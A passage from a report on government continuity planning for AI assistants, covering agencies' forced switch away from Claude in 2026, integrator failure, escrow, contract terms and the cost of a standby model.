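A second model would not have kept Ed running, because the district had lost the people who operated the software around the model. Checking the supplier's accounts before signing is sensible but might not have exposed the problem, since prosecutors allege that AllHere gave false figures even to its investors. The benefits office would be better protected if another contractor could take over the assistant without the integrator's cooperation. For that, the office would need a current copy of the code and prompts, and a cloud hosting account in its own name. If the account belongs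 to the integrator, the host can cut off the service as soon as the integrator stops paying.

### Agencies that had to stop using Claude

The largest forced replacement so far followed President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Some agencies switched in days, while the Department of Defense took about seven months.

| Agency | What it used Claude for | What it did |
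|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tested xAI's Grok |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Disabled it and sent staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries and drafting | Stopped the trial |
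| NASA | Two chatbots, one still planned | Said it would meet a six-month deadline |
| Department of Defense | Intelligence analysis in the Maven system, and other classified work | Moved to OpenAI's and xAI's models |

Most of the civilian cases come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers' move "has proceeded easily", which is plausible because programmers can switch coding tools within a day. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) describes the message that directed health staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

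State's switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 left StateChat with built-in knowledge that was 13 months older, which matters for staff who follow foreign governments. Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Employees who had set up custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after the order, to move them to another approved model. A source told FedScoop that the order vindicated the department's decision to build StateChat on several models. That decision probably made the switch quicker, but it did not ensure that the replacement was as good.

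If State followed Anthropic's retirement dates, it would have had to stop using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 30 November, so the order brought the switch forward by nine months. GPT-4.1 was a poor replacement because OpenAI will stop serving it less than eleven months after the order. Even if State uses Microsoft's government cloud, it can use GPT-4.1 only until October 2027.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) handled the uncertainty more carefully. It switched off general access to Claude at once, but told its divisions' technology chiefs to identify which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, and to change nothing yet. This turned out well because a court blocked the order, and on 3 April the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's tools to the "status quo", as Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*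 recounts. Any agency that spent March rewriting its systems did so for an order that lasted five weeks. But waiting is reasonable only if staff can do the work another way in the meantime.

The Department of Defense had a harder job because it ran Claude inside classified systems, where every replacement needs testing. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Department's 180 days had already run out by then. In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Department had stopped using Claude. The Department could take this long because its own installed copies kept working throughout, whereas an agency using a shared hosted model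 could have lost access within hours.

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong reason to describe the replacements as an improvement. The Department may have compared the models' error rates on the same tasks, but Michael gave reporters only users' impressions.

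The public record of these switches is thin and consists mostly of officials' statements from the first weeks. It covers what agencies switched to much better than what they had to rebuild. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but Treasury's did not, despite its 100 engineers. NASA's listed Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic had retired from its own platforms in October 2025. Either NASA was using it through a cloud company with a later retirement date, or the entry was out of date.

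### Has a model update broken a public service?

Documented cases of a language model's update or retirement breaking a public service by itself are hard to find. Los Angeles lost its chatbot because the supplier ran out of money, and the State Department lost 13 months of knowledge because of a presidential order. The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone who used ChatGPT, presumably including some government workers, but that doesn't show that it broke a public service, for example by causing a benefits office to send wrong letters.

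This is weak evidence that such failures are rare. If a retired model stopped the letter assistant, the office would probably record a computer outage without mentioning the model. If a new version omitted appeal rights from some refusals, the errors would show up one at a time at hearings and look like caseworkers' mistakes. Agencies that don't list which model a system uses can't easily trace these problems to a model change.

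Agencies could improve their records by listing each system's exact model snapshot, host, retirement date and date of last change in their inventories. They could also report any AI outage that lasts more than a day and any fault that leads them to correct notices they have sent, and say which layer caused the problem. Auditors don't need to wait for new rules, because developers publish the dates when they retire models. For example, auditors could request help-desk tickets from the week of 30 November 2026 from every agency that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and see whose systems stopped.

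### Preparing to leave

An office can do most of the work of replacing an assistant long before it has to. The first step is to list everything the assistant depends on, including the integrator's own suppliers. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in its cybersecurity centre through a product from Andesite AI, which reached the model through Amazon's cloud, so a list of the department's own suppliers would have shown only Andesite.

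For each item, the office should record the version, account owner, contract end date and retirement date. OpenAI and Microsoft publish retirement dates in a form that software can read, so the program that checks the assistant's settings each night could check these too. If the cloud account is in the office's name, Microsoft's warnings will go to the office instead of only to the integrator.

The office then needs a second model that has passed its tests. It should come from a different developer, and preferably run on a different host, because an order or a bankruptcy could make everything from one company unavailable at once. The office should also check when the second model retires, because two models of the same age may retire within weeks of each other.

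Prompts are easy to move if the office keeps them as plain text in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, and customers who used it had to move their prompts into their own code. The office should separate its rules ("state the appeal deadline") from workarounds for one model's habits ("do not apologise twice"), because only the rules are certain to be useful with the next model. It should also check its code, because a program that worked with one model may fail with its replacement. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change certain randomness settings, so a program written for an older Claude model could get only errors.

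Zava argues that when buyers sign a contract, they should secure the right to export their data, and that they should keep a "warm fallback", an alternative that is already running. The most valuable exports are the test letters, the caseworkers' corrections and the logs, because they let a new contractor start testing in its first week. Receiving a copy every month is much safer than having a right to ask for one at the end, since a company that no longer has staff can't answer the request.

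Help from the outgoing integrator covers what the documents leave out. The contract could require the integrator to work with its successor for 60 days at the usual hourly rate, and let the office withhold the final month's fee until the new contractor has the assistant running. This works when the two sides part on decent terms, but it would have helped little with AllHere.

### Escrow for code and weights

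In escrow, the supplier deposits material with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event happens. Buyers of ordinary software have long used it for source code, and it suits the integrator's part of the assistant. The deposit should include the code, the prompts, the filter settings, the program that builds the search index, and instructions for assembling them.

Nobody looks at the deposit until an emergency. By then, the integrator may have stopped updating it two years earlier, or the code may rely on a paid component or a password missing from the deposit. Once a year, the office could pay another contractor to build a working copy from the deposit alone and run the test letters through it. If the copy fails, the integrator is still around to fix the deposit.

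American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer keep using licensed software after the supplier goes bankrupt, including under an escrow agreement attached to the licence. But courts often won't enforce a term that takes effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy, so it is safer to tie the release from escrow to an earlier event, such as five working days without support.

Escrow is a much worse fit for a closed model's weights. Each deposit would add to the risk of theft, and if the weights were released from escrow, the office would need a licence to use them as well as the servers and engineers to run them. Escrow agreements also usually cover a supplier's failure, but most models disappear because a developer that is still in business decides to stop serving them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again some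 day, but that gives customers no right to them now.

### Deletion and the 25% cap

Before anything is deleted, the office should export its records, run them through the new system, and set aside anything needed for open appeals. The old integrator should then delete the letters, logs, backups and any custom weights trained on the letters, and get written confirmation from each company that handled them. After AllHere closed, it would have been hard to find anyone to sign such a confirmation, which is a reason to let a supplier hold only recent letters.

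If the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause makes the contractor liable for decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the affected task or delivery order, as Will reported. The June draft had left the percentage to the contracting officer, according to Jenner & Block. In its August comments, the trade group ACT argued that liability for these costs would make government contracts look unstable and discourage small businesses. The fixed cap partly answers that complaint, because an integrator can calculate the most it would owe.

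Suppose the benefits office had copied this term. At the integrator's fee of $25,000 a month, a one-year order would be worth $300,000 and the cap would be $75,000. A single three-year order would raise the cap to $225,000. The office would recover nothing under the term if the developer retired the model or a government order removed it, since neither is the integrator's fault. If the integrator collapsed, the office would have a valid claim, but the company would have no money to pay it. If the office held back 5% of each monthly fee until the handover, it would have $30,000 after two years. Small integrators would dislike this, and some would add the cost to their bids.

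### What a standby is worth

A standby model costs little while it is idle, because hosts usually charge for each request. Most of the expense is the work of keeping it ready. Suppose the integrator spends one eight-hour day a month on the standby's prompt and code at $150 an hour, or $14,400 a year. Suppose also that caseworkers score its drafts of 1,000 test letters every three months. At three minutes a draft and $50 an hour, the scoring costs $10,000 a year. With a little for running the model, the total is about $25,000 a year.

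Without a standby, caseworkers would write all 1,900 letters a day by hand. If writing a letter takes 15 minutes and checking a draft takes three, the extra 12 minutes a letter would add up to 380 hours a day across the office. That would cost $19,000 a day and take 48 extra people. The office almost certainly doesn't have them, so many of the letters would wait. A ten-day outage would cost $190,000, so the standby would pay for itself if the chance of such an outage was more than about one in eight each year. In 2026, several federal agencies lost access to a model overnight.

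The standby can also be worse than the main model and still be worth using. At $125 for each wrong reply, its extra errors would have to reach about 150 letters a day, or 8% of the total, before they cost as much as writing every letter by hand. That comparison leaves out the harm to claimants, so caseworkers should keep writing the roughly 100 daily refusals themselves until the office trusts the standby's drafts. The standby wouldn't help if the integrator failed, since the integrator runs both models, so the office also needs the yearly rebuild from the deposit.

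For a small office with 1,000 letters a month, a day without the assistant would cost about $480, and ten days would cost less than a fifth of the price of a standby. The office would do better to spend the money on keeping enough caseworkers who can still write the letters.
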